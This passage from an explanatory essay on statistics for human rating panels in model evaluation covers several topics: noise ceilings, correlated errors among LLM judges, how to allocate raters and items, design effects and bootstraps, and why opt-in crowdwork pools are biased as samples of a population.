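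In one case study, Resnick and colleagues evaluated a classifier that the technology company Jigsaw built to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment. Using the logarithmic score on a random sample of 2,000 comments, they found a rater equivalence of 4.24. After they adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match how often people saw an attack, the equivalence rose to 7.63.

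The original study found that the classifier beat groups of three raters and lost to groups of five. That study scored the classifier against the majority vote of ten people and used a sample with extra comments from blocked users, so the two results don't contradict each other. The 7.63 figure also has a wide margin of error because the power curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the classifier's score would move the figure by several raters.

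Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use leave-one-out scoring to decide whether a model may replace human annotators. They set aside one annotator at a time and check, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. They then use a statistical test to determine whether the model does at least about as well as the person, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

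This is a reasonable test for labelling work in which a typical annotator's judgment is good enough. But it can reward a model for always giving the popular answer, so passing it is not evidence that the model reproduces the spread of opinion. A model that always said yes to the street question would agree with the other eight raters as often as each yes voter does, and three times as often as each no voter does.

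### How high could any model score?

A *noise ceiling* is the highest score a model could reach given how much the raters disagree. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that estimates from photographs how safe a street feels. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.26 with local people's ratings. The noise ceiling was 0.74, so disagreement among the raters explains some of the shortfall but far from all of it. A version that scored 44% better on the developers' own benchmark matched the local ratings no more closely.

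Estimating a ceiling from a few raters per item is difficult. Since no match score can exceed the share of the most common answer, the lowest possible error on the street question is 0.40. A random panel of three agrees unanimously 28% of the time and otherwise splits 2 to 1, so its apparent minimum error averages only 0.24. A researcher who took 0.24 as the true minimum would think that a model with an error of 0.40 could still improve a lot, even though 0.40 is already the lowest possible error.

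*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined this problem in GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with emotion labels from about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error was 0.26 using the observed label shares and 0.39 using a method that corrects for small samples. A widely used classifier had an error of 0.39, so it had considerable room to improve by the first estimate but none by the corrected one.

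Two other problems have opposite effects. If the same labels determine both the ceiling and the classifier's score, the ceiling can follow the annotators' random errors, and a classifier may appear superhuman. Inoshita therefore estimates the ceiling from some of each item's annotators and scores the classifier against the others. If some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, treating it all as real difference of opinion makes the unavoidable error look too large. Inoshita estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly and removes the effect of those answers.

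Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on these choices. A share above 1 is impossible, so the highest estimates must be wrong. After further checks, Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. This bound can be used to reject the idea that every error is the model's fault, but it can't show whether the classifier is close to its limit.

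### Nine model judges against 100 people

Some researchers use several models as a panel of judges, hoping that their different answers will resemble human disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 of the MNLI items for which Nie and colleagues had collected answers from 100 people each, so the human distribution is unusually precise. Each model gave one answer per item, and Kohli compared the distribution of the nine votes with the human one.

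| Human disagreement | Items | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 334 | 0.192 |
| Medium | 333 | 0.261 |
| High | 333 | 0.345 |
| All items | 1,000 | 0.266 |

The models' votes thus matched the human answers least on the items where people disagreed most, which is where a panel's spread would be most useful.

Some of the rise comes from having only nine votes, which Kohli didn't correct for. Nine people drawn at random would be 0.11 away on average from a population split 80/20, and 0.18 away from one split evenly three ways. So even a panel of nine humans would score worse on the more divided items. But 0.345 is nearly twice what chance would produce in the most divided case, so the number of votes can't explain the whole rise.

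The likely reason for the rest is that the models tend to make the same choices. Kohli counted a vote as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 people, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Varying the prompt and the temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9.

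Some of these votes are hard to call errors, because most of the 51 items were among those with high human disagreement, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the same answer as the models. When opinion is that divided, it is a bigger problem that all nine models chose the same answer than that they chose a minority one.

Human votes were also correlated by this measure, since people tend to disagree with the majority on the same ambiguous items. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on this dataset. The estimate treats the labels as anonymous draws, so it can't account for raters who consistently agree with each other. It still suggests that replacing human raters with a similar number of models would lose much of the variety the panel was meant to capture.

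## How many raters and how many questions

A researcher who compares models with a panel must choose how many questions to ask and how many raters answer each one. With N questions and K raters per question, the study collects N × K ratings, and most of its cost depends on that product. A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover one rater on each of 1,000 questions or 100 raters on each of ten.

### Precision on a single question

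If the researcher only wants to know about car-free streets, the number of raters is all that matters. The margin-of-error formula is the same as for repeated draws from a model, with K raters in place of m draws. For a 60% share, the 95% margin is about 32 percentage points either way with nine raters, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters.

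The formula is rough for nine raters because it assumes the panel's share varies smoothly, when each rater changes it by 11 points. About one random panel in 100 from this city would unanimously say yes, and the formula would then give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. It runs from 70% to 100% for a unanimous panel and from 35% to 88% for the 6 to 3 panel, so the 6 to 3 result is compatible with a large majority in the city for either answer.

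These margins assume a simple random sample. Weighting a panel to resemble the population usually widens them.

### Splitting a budget between items and raters

Most studies average a score over many items, so errors on different items partly cancel out. An extra rating reduces the chance error from individual raters whether it goes to an old item or a new one. On a new item, it also makes the average depend less on which items the study includes. For scores that are linear in the raters' shares, such as the match score and the quadratic score, the most precise average therefore comes from one rater per item and as many items as possible. This assumes that all ratings cost the same and that each comes from a different person.

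The argument fails for distances between distributions, which small panels inflate however many items there are.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find the best split, for several scores, between many items with few raters each (the forest) and few items with many raters each (the tree). Korn and Welty compare the choice to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people all try the same 50 meals.

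The researchers fitted a Dirichlet distribution to a real dataset so that the simulated items would divide people about as much as the real ones did. This distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. For each simulated item, the program draws K human answers and K answers from Model A, all from the same answer distribution, so Model A is a perfect match for the raters. Model B's answers come from a distorted version of that distribution, which makes it worse by design.

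The program then scores both models against the human answers and records the difference. To see what difference chance alone would produce, it mixes the two models' answers at random and scores them again. Repeating this many times gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the recorded one if the models were equally good. The researchers looked for the smallest budget that gave a p-value below 0.05.

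They fitted the simulator to five sets of ratings, which covered toxic comments on social media, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive texts rated by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for two of the four scores, and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. Accuracy here is the top-answer version of the majority-vote score.

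| Dataset | Options | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 500 ratings, K = 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 ratings, K = 1 | 250 ratings, K = 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 ratings, K = 100 | 250 ratings, K = 240 |

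Accuracy benefited mostly from more items, while total variation distance benefited mostly from more raters. On every dataset, at least one score needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and this minimum was almost always reached with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few.

Adding raters can make accuracy less informative. Accuracy ignores the size of a majority, so with enough draws from each model it can't distinguish two models that have the same most common answer. In simulations with 2,500 toxicity ratings, Model A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, 56% with 25 raters on each of 100 items, and 23% with 250 raters on each of ten items, where ties are common. The corresponding figures for total variation distance were 86%, 77% and 87%.

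The exception is the tweet question with 12 options, where finding the most common answer takes many raters. In simulated datasets with one dominant answer, the best number of raters per question (K) for accuracy was 1 for questions with two options, 10 for five options and 80 for 12 options.

### How far the 1,000-rating result goes

Some of these designs include very few questions. A thousand ratings with 120 raters per question cover only eight questions, and 250 ratings with 240 per question cover one. Such designs can work in a simulator built to make Model B worse. A real model may be better than its rival on some questions and worse on others, and a study with eight questions would probably miss this. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other ways of distorting Model B and couldn't afford to check the results by collecting new ratings.

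In the simulator, K is also the number of answers drawn from each model, so some of the benefit of a larger K may come from measuring the models better. Drawing more answers from a model is usually much cheaper than hiring raters.

The design that was best for detecting a difference was not the best for measuring its size. At the budgets in the table, the confidence intervals for the difference in total variation distance were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. Using more raters per item widened the intervals but increased the difference even more, which made it easier to detect. I think the study shows that distance measures need more than a handful of raters per item, but I would not conclude from it that eight questions are enough.

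The sample sizes also concern only whether a study can tell two models apart, not whether its raters represent a population, because the simulated raters and Model A share the same answer distributions by design. Suppose one model says yes to car-free streets 75% of the time and another 60%. With enough raters from the crowdwork site, whose members split 75/25, a study would find with a tiny p-value that the 75% model is better. But the 60% model is better for the city, which splits 60/40. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) states the same limit for its own simulations, which account for chance sampling errors but not for bias.

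A study that preceded *Forest vs Tree* found that far more ratings were needed. The researchers simulated rating scales rather than categories, using seven datasets, and found that five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common scores. With 1,000 items, a study needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to tell two models apart by their average distance from the raters' mean. The figure is probably higher partly because many of the simulated models differed only slightly, and smaller differences take more ratings to detect.

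The best way to split a fixed budget between raters and items again depended on the score. The average distance benefited from more raters, in some cases up to 100 per item. A score that counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters benefited more from additional items. If one model is clearly closer on an item, a slightly better estimate of the raters' mean won't change that result.

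Both studies build on a simulator from *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023). Wein and colleagues fixed the design at 1,000 items with five ratings each and asked how best to calculate a p-value from it. They knew the true p-value because they had simulated the data. When one model was slightly worse than the other, using only the first of the five ratings gave a p-value that was off by at least 0.06, more than the usual 0.05 threshold. Resampling the items and keeping all five ratings reduced the error to below 0.002 with the best choice of score.

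### When further ratings stop helping

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many labels per item a model needs to learn how people disagree. Using items for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 labels each, Kohli trained models on random subsets of the labels and measured how much of the full set's improvement over training on majority votes remained.

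| Labels per item | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The second column measures how closely the model matched the human answer distribution, and the third measures how well it identified the items that divide people. The divergence depends most on the share of the most common answer, which a few labels are enough to estimate roughly. Measuring disagreement also requires the shares of the rarer answers.

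These figures are about training, and Kohli kept the set of items the same throughout, so they don't show how to divide a budget. But one of Kohli's checks applies directly to panels. Disagreement among three raters correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with ten raters and 0.85 with 20. A researcher who wants to find the most divisive questions therefore needs more than a few raters on each.

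Other work favours labelling more items over collecting more votes on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three datasets, the second extra vote helped less than half as much as the first in predicting the rest of a panel's votes. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about yes/no comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large. These results are compatible with *Forest vs Tree*, because predicting votes across many items is a different goal from measuring how votes split on each item.

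### Many ratings from few people

All these calculations are too optimistic if the same people rate many items. Someone who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next, so a person's twentieth rating adds less information than a first rating from somebody new.

Suppose 50 raters each rate 20 different items, and no two of them rate the same item. The study has 1,000 ratings. If the correlation between two ratings by the same person is 0.1, the variance of the average rating is larger than for 1,000 independent ratings by a factor of

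1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

This factor is called the *design effect*. A design effect also reduced the nine model judges to about two effective votes. Dividing 1,000 by 2.9 gives an *effective sample size* of about 345, so the study is as precise as a simple random sample of 345 ratings. For an average of 60%, the margin of error is 5.2 points instead of 3.0.

The loss can be enormous in large datasets. If the 18 annotators of the hate speech dataset described earlier had divided the work equally, and the correlation were again 0.1, their 86,529 judgments would be equivalent to only about 180 independent ones.

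Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula that covers both raters and items. If all raters do the same amount of work and all items get the same number of ratings, it simplifies to

variance of the average = V × (a/R + b/N + c/T)

Here V is the variance of a single rating, R is the number of raters, N is the number of items and T is the total number of ratings. The shares of V that come from lasting differences between raters, differences between items, and everything else are a, b and c respectively, and they add up to 1.

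The term a/R doesn't depend on the number of items, so adding items shrinks the other two terms but leaves the error from having few people unchanged. The table shows this for a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.7, with an average of 60%.

| Raters | Items | Raters per item | Total ratings | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
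| 50 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 345 | ±5.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 213 | ±6.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 79 | ±10.8 points |
| 9 | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 88 | ±10.2 points |

Nine people who each answer 1,000 questions provide 9,000 ratings, but these carry only as much information as 88 independent ratings. Asking them 10,000 questions instead would reduce the margin only from 10.2 points to 10.1. The design with 20 questions has the opposite problem, since its 50 raters can't make up for so few questions if the researcher wants to generalize to others of the same kind.

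Perception researchers face the same limit. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates that, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, a study needs 450 participants with one stimulus, 300 with two and 205 with 16. Using 16 times as many stimuli therefore cuts the number of participants by only about half.

*Forest vs Tree* treats ratings of different items as independent. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. In DICES, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every item and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across items.

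In the toxicity data, each group of raters had rated a batch of 20 comments. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed to separate the models by accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In several cases, measures of the whole distribution still needed only 1,000 ratings on both datasets. But those results are for a Model B with noise in 30% of its answers. With noise in 20%, accuracy couldn't separate the models on DICES even with 50,000 ratings.

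### Intervals that allow for both raters and items

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the score. Resampling individual ratings would treat them as independent. Owen shows that, for about 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling this way would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

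Owen's *pigeonhole bootstrap* resamples raters and items separately:

1. Arrange the ratings in a table with one row per rater and one column per item.
2. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw the items in the same way, independently of the raters.
4. Count each rating as many times as its rater was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn.
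5. Calculate the score from these ratings.
6. Repeat the process a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In an example of the fourth step from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a resample includes a participant twice and an item three times, so each of that participant's answers to the item counts six times.

To compare two models, the researcher should score both on each resample and record the difference. A rater who is harsh towards both models then affects the difference much less than a rater who consistently favours one. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that the same method works with more than two sources of variation, so the researcher could also resample prompt wordings.

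McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. The pigeonhole bootstrap usually gives intervals that are slightly too wide. For the design in the table with 50 raters and 20 items, they are about 8% too wide by Owen's approximation. Resampling individual ratings would give intervals less than a third of the correct width.

If the conclusion is only about the questions in the study, the researcher should resample the raters and keep the questions fixed. A resampled panel contains fewer distinct people than the original, so its distance from the model tends to be larger. It is therefore safer to correct the original distance estimate for small-panel bias and use the standard deviation of the resampled distances as its standard error. With only nine raters, no resampling method can make up for the kinds of people the panel lacks.

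### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

The right design depends on how much raters and items vary, which a researcher can estimate from a small pilot study. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, calls the pilot a G-study and the choice of design that follows D-study. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the error variance for comparing models when every rater judges every item:

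σ²(model × item)/N + σ²(model × rater)/R + σ²(rest)/(N × R)

The first term measures how much the models' relative performance changes from question to question, and the second measures how much it changes from rater to rater. If the second term is large, hiring more raters helps more than writing more questions.

The researcher should first decide which score to use, how small a difference matters, and whether the conclusion should apply only to the questions asked or also to others like them. In the pilot, perhaps 20 people answer the same 20 questions, and each person's answers are recorded under an identifier. Asking each person some questions twice helps distinguish settled but unusual views from careless answers.

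Suppose the pilot gives the shares used in the table above (0.1 for raters, 0.2 for items and 0.7 for the rest), and the researcher wants a margin of 5 points on an average of 60%. One design that achieves this has 100 raters and 200 questions, with ten questions per rater and five raters per question, for a total of 1,000 ratings. With 50 raters answering 20 questions each, the margin would be 5.8 points. With 100 raters but only 50 questions, it would be 7.2 points. The researcher can work out what each option would cost, including recruiting and training each new rater, and choose the cheapest one that is precise enough.

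Estimates from 20 people are uncertain, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with less favourable values. If differences between raters made up 0.2 of the variance instead of 0.1, and the rest 0.6, the margin for the first design would rise from 5.0 to 5.8 points.

These formulas don't apply to majority-vote scores or total variation distances, so the researcher has to use simulation. One way is to resample the pilot's raters and items up to the planned size, add random errors to a copy of the model's answers, and check how often the study would detect that the copy is worse. Pandita and colleagues used a similar procedure in their follow-up but warn that enlarging a small group of raters this way is a poor substitute for a large one.

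A study can also use more raters for some questions than for others. Five raters per question are enough for a precise average match score over 200 questions, but they reveal little about how people split on any one question. With another 1,000 ratings, the researcher could have 100 people rate each of ten of those questions and measure each split to within about 10 points.

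## When a rater panel can be read like a poll

With enough raters, a researcher can measure precisely how the members of a crowdwork site split on car-free streets. How people came to be in the panel determines whether the result also describes the views of a city's residents. Pollsters face the same problem.

### What a poll needs

A poll supports conclusions about a population if four conditions hold. The pollster has defined the population, for example as everyone aged 18 or over who lives in the city. A list, called the *sampling frame*, covers that population. The pollster selects people from the list at random, and each person's chance of being selected is known and above zero. The people who don't answer have the same opinions as those who do, or differ only in ways that the pollster can adjust for.

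In a *probability sample*, each person has a known chance of being selected, but the chances don't have to be equal. In *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov*, Lohr (2026) gives the example of a population of 1,000 female and 4,000 male engineers. A researcher who samples 100 of each selects one woman in 10 and one man in 40. Counting each woman's answer 10 times and each man's 40 times restores the right proportions. These multipliers are called *weights*. Researchers can't calculate them this way for people who selected themselves.

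Pew starts with a list of US home addresses, picks some at random and sends letters to them, as Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling explains. Nobody can join its panel uninvited. In an *opt-in sample*, people volunteer, often because an advert offers a reward. Crowdwork pools are opt-in samples, and they fall short on all four conditions:

| Condition | Panel recruited by post | Crowdwork pool |
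|---|---|---|
| Defined population | All adults in the city | Often not stated |
| Frame that covers it | Nearly all home addresses | Only people who have joined the site |
| Known chances of selection | Set by the random draw | Unknown, since members choose their own tasks |
| Non-response | The pollster knows which addresses didn't reply | The researcher usually can't tell who saw the task and ignored it |

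Stating the population fixes the first problem. Inviting site members at random would fix the third, but only for conclusions about members, because residents who never joined would still have no chance of being selected.

Good polls also miss people. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey could reach only the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number, according to *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021). The error from such a gap is the share of people missed multiplied by the difference in opinion between those covered and those missed. If a city poll missed 19% of adults, and they were 25 points less likely to say yes than the rest, the result would be about 5 points too high. The same formula applies to people who are invited but don't answer, and their share is usually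 much larger.

### Size does not cure selection

Suppose the city has a million adults, of whom 600,000 would say yes to car-free streets. Supporters join a crowdwork site at twice the rate of opponents. If 2% of supporters and 1% of opponents join, the pool has 12,000 supporters and 4,000 opponents, a 75/25 split. If 20% and 10% join, the pool is ten times larger and still splits 75/25. Even if every supporter and half of the opponents joined, the pool would contain 80% of the city's adults and still overstate support by 15 points.

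Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that gives the error of any sample average, however the researcher obtained the sample:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The identity follows from algebra and needs no statistical assumptions, provided that people answer truthfully.

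For the pool of 16,000, f is 0.016, so √((1 − f)/f) ≈ 7.84. σ is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49 and ρ is 0.039. The product is 0.039 × 7.84 × 0.49 ≈ 0.15, which is the 15-point error.

Meng shows that in a simple random sample from a population of N people, the squared correlation averages 1/(N − 1), so in a city of a million a typical correlation is 0.001. The pool's correlation of 0.039, which most researchers would call negligible, is 39 times as large, so the pool's error is 39 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

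The 16,000 volunteers estimate the city's split about as well as 11 randomly chosen adults would. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of 0.24/n, which equals the volunteers' squared error of 0.15² when n is about 11. This version of the effective sample size counts bias as well as chance error. It is still about 11 for 160,000 volunteers, because ρ rises to 0.13 and cancels the benefit of the extra people. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Someone who treated the 16,000 as a random sample would report 75% with a margin of error of 0.7 points, although the estimate is off by 15 points.

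Very small correlations matter in large populations. Meng used a survey about the 2016 American presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. The negative value means that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

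Estimating ρ requires a figure from outside the sample, such as an election result, because the sample has no data on people who did not take part. For the street question, no such figure would exist until the city held a referendum.

Bradley and colleagues had an outside figure, the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared it with three online surveys:

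| Survey | Answers | Recruited from | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Addresses with an email or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

If the official count was off by up to 5%, the errors were 14–20, 11–17 and 1–7 percentage points. The Axios–Ipsos confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse intervals almost always missed it. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

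Unlike ordinary opt-in polls, both large surveys chose whom to invite at random, Facebook from its users and the Census Bureau from households. Random selection is therefore not enough to make a survey accurate if the sampling frame has gaps or the people who reply are unusual. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

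Both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few points in January to the May figures.

### Quotas, weights and multilevel models

Researchers can correct for some of the differences between a panel and a population. They can set *quotas* during recruitment. If 40% of the city's adults are under 40, a researcher recruiting a panel of 100 accepts 40 people under 40 and turns away any others in that age group.

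*Weighting* is done after the answers are collected, and counts some answers more than others. In an opt-in sample, each person's chance of selection is unknown, so the weights can't start from it. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study of online volunteers, Mercer (2026) gave everyone an initial weight of 1, then adjusted the weights until the sample matched census figures on age, gender, education, race and region.

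On the street question, suppose that 90% of adults under 40 and 40% of older adults would say yes. With 40% of the city under 40, that makes 60% overall. A panel of 100 from the crowdwork site has too many young people:

| Age | Share of city | Raters | Raters who say yes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 70 | 63 | 40/70 ≈ 0.57 |
| 40 and over | 60% | 30 | 12 | 60/30 = 2 |

Without weights, 75% of the panel says yes. With weights, the younger raters contribute 63 × 0.57 = 36 and the older ones 12 × 2 = 24, for a total of 60%, which is the city's true figure. Weighting also lowers the 90/10 model's match score from 0.70 to 0.58 and doubles its total variation distance from 0.15 to 0.30.

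Weighting costs precision because the result now depends heavily on 30 people. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

100² / (70 × 0.57² + 30 × 2²) ≈ 70

So the weighted panel is about as precise as a random sample of 70. This formula accounts only for chance error, not bias. By a similar calculation, weighting reduced the Household Pulse Survey's 75,000 answers to the equivalent of about 16,000, which would have been plenty if the sample had been unbiased.

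In a very small panel, weighting can do more harm than good. If only three of the nine raters are 40 or over, each of them determines 20% of the weighted result, so it moves by 20 points if one of them changes their answer.

Weighting on many characteristics at once runs into a similar problem. Four age bands, four levels of education, two genders and ten districts make 320 groups, so a panel of 200 would leave at least 120 of them empty. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* gets around this in two steps:

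1. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from age, education, gender and district. The model combines each group's own answers with the pattern in the rest of the data. If a group has only two raters and both say yes, its estimate isn't 100%, because the model pulls it back towards what it would expect for people of that age, education, gender and district.
2. The researcher uses the model to predict the share of yes answers in all 320 groups, including the empty ones, and averages the predictions in proportion to the number of residents in each group. With only the two age groups above, this would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6.

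Quotas, weighting and multilevel regression all assume that, within each group, people who became raters would answer the question the same way as people who didn't. The assumption holds in the example above because age is the only reason the panel differs from the city.

Weighting by age fails if supporters join twice as readily as opponents of the same age, perhaps because they spend more time online. The pool again splits 75/25 between yes and no, but 95% of its members under 40 say yes instead of 90%, and 57% of its older members say yes instead of 40%. Weighting by age gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.57 ≈ 72%. The weighted panel matches the population's age profile exactly but still overstates support by 12 points. The researcher could not detect this error from the panel's answers alone.

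Only 14% of respondents to the Household Pulse Survey had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Weighting corrected this and brought the racial mix close to the census figures, yet in late May the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and living in a rural area, which the weights did not include, played a part.

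They also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. This raised its overestimate from 1 to 2 percentage points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. The difference between the two surveys therefore came mostly from recruitment rather than the choice of weights.

A characteristic is worth weighting on if it is related to both joining the panel and the answer. For the street question, car ownership would probably help more than gender, if the city knows how many of its adults own a car. A developer who trains a model on the ratings can get the effect of weighting by copying ratings from under-represented groups. This relies on the same assumption, since the copies contain only the opinions of people who joined.

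### How much demographics explain

The make-up of a panel affects its ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the crowdwork site Prolific, aiming for a balance of genders, ages, ethnicities and political views. Each person rated five replies that a chatbot without safety filters had given to gender-related prompts. They used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

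Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the replies about 41% less helpful than the youngest participants did.

These differences are smaller than they sound. The percentages come from an ordinal regression, which estimates odds, so "18% less toxic" most likely means that the odds of a higher rating were 18% lower. If 50% of women gave a reply a high toxicity rating, about 45% of men would. With equal numbers of men and women, gender would explain about 0.25% of the variance in who gives a high rating. By the same reasoning, the 44% difference is equivalent to 50% of one group and 59% of the other giving a high rating, which would explain less than 1% of the variance.

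Other results from the study support this. Ali and colleagues tested gender, age, politics and ethnicity against each of the five qualities and found statistically significant relationships in only seven of the 20 combinations. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, each political camp and each of the two ethnic groups compared.

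If demographics explain so little, weighting on them can't correct much. When men and women differ by 5 points, an all-female panel is only 2.5 points away from a balanced one, so balancing the genders can remove at most that much error. In the street example, weighting by age could correct a 15-point error because age explained 25% of the variance. I would not expect such a large correction in real safety ratings.

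Small differences between groups of raters can still affect models trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Scores for emotional awareness or toxicity changed by 3 to 5 percentage points when the ratings came from liberal rather than conservative participants, white rather than Black participants, or women rather than men. All the prompts concerned gender, so the gender gap may be smaller on other subjects.

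Two groups can also find a reply equally harmful but rate it differently, because one saves the top of the scale for extreme cases. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) developed two measures to help separate a group's opinions from its use of the scale. The first measures whether each higher score from a group means an item is more likely to be unsafe, as judged by trained raters or by the rest of the crowd. The second measures whether the group's scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. A group that uses only the two ends of a scale can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. Weighting doesn't correct for differences in how groups use the scale, because it changes only how much each score counts.

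Researchers can test a pool more directly by giving some of the same items to a second pool. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* compares agreement between two pools with agreement within each by dividing the kappa between the pools by the square root of the product of the kappas within them. Kappas of 0.50 and 0.40 within the pools and 0.30 between them give 0.30/√(0.50 × 0.40) ≈ 0.67. A value near 1 would mean that the pools differ by little more than the noise within each. If the second pool is a small probability sample of the target population, a low value is good evidence that the first pool is a poor substitute.

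### Careless and dishonest answers

So far the raters have all given their real opinions. Many people in opt-in samples don't, because they earn more by finishing surveys quickly.

Mercer surveyed 11,114 American volunteers in November 2024 and asked four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said that they had been to the International Space Station, and 6% said that they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one of the four. Other pools may contain fewer false answers, since a researcher interviewed in Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

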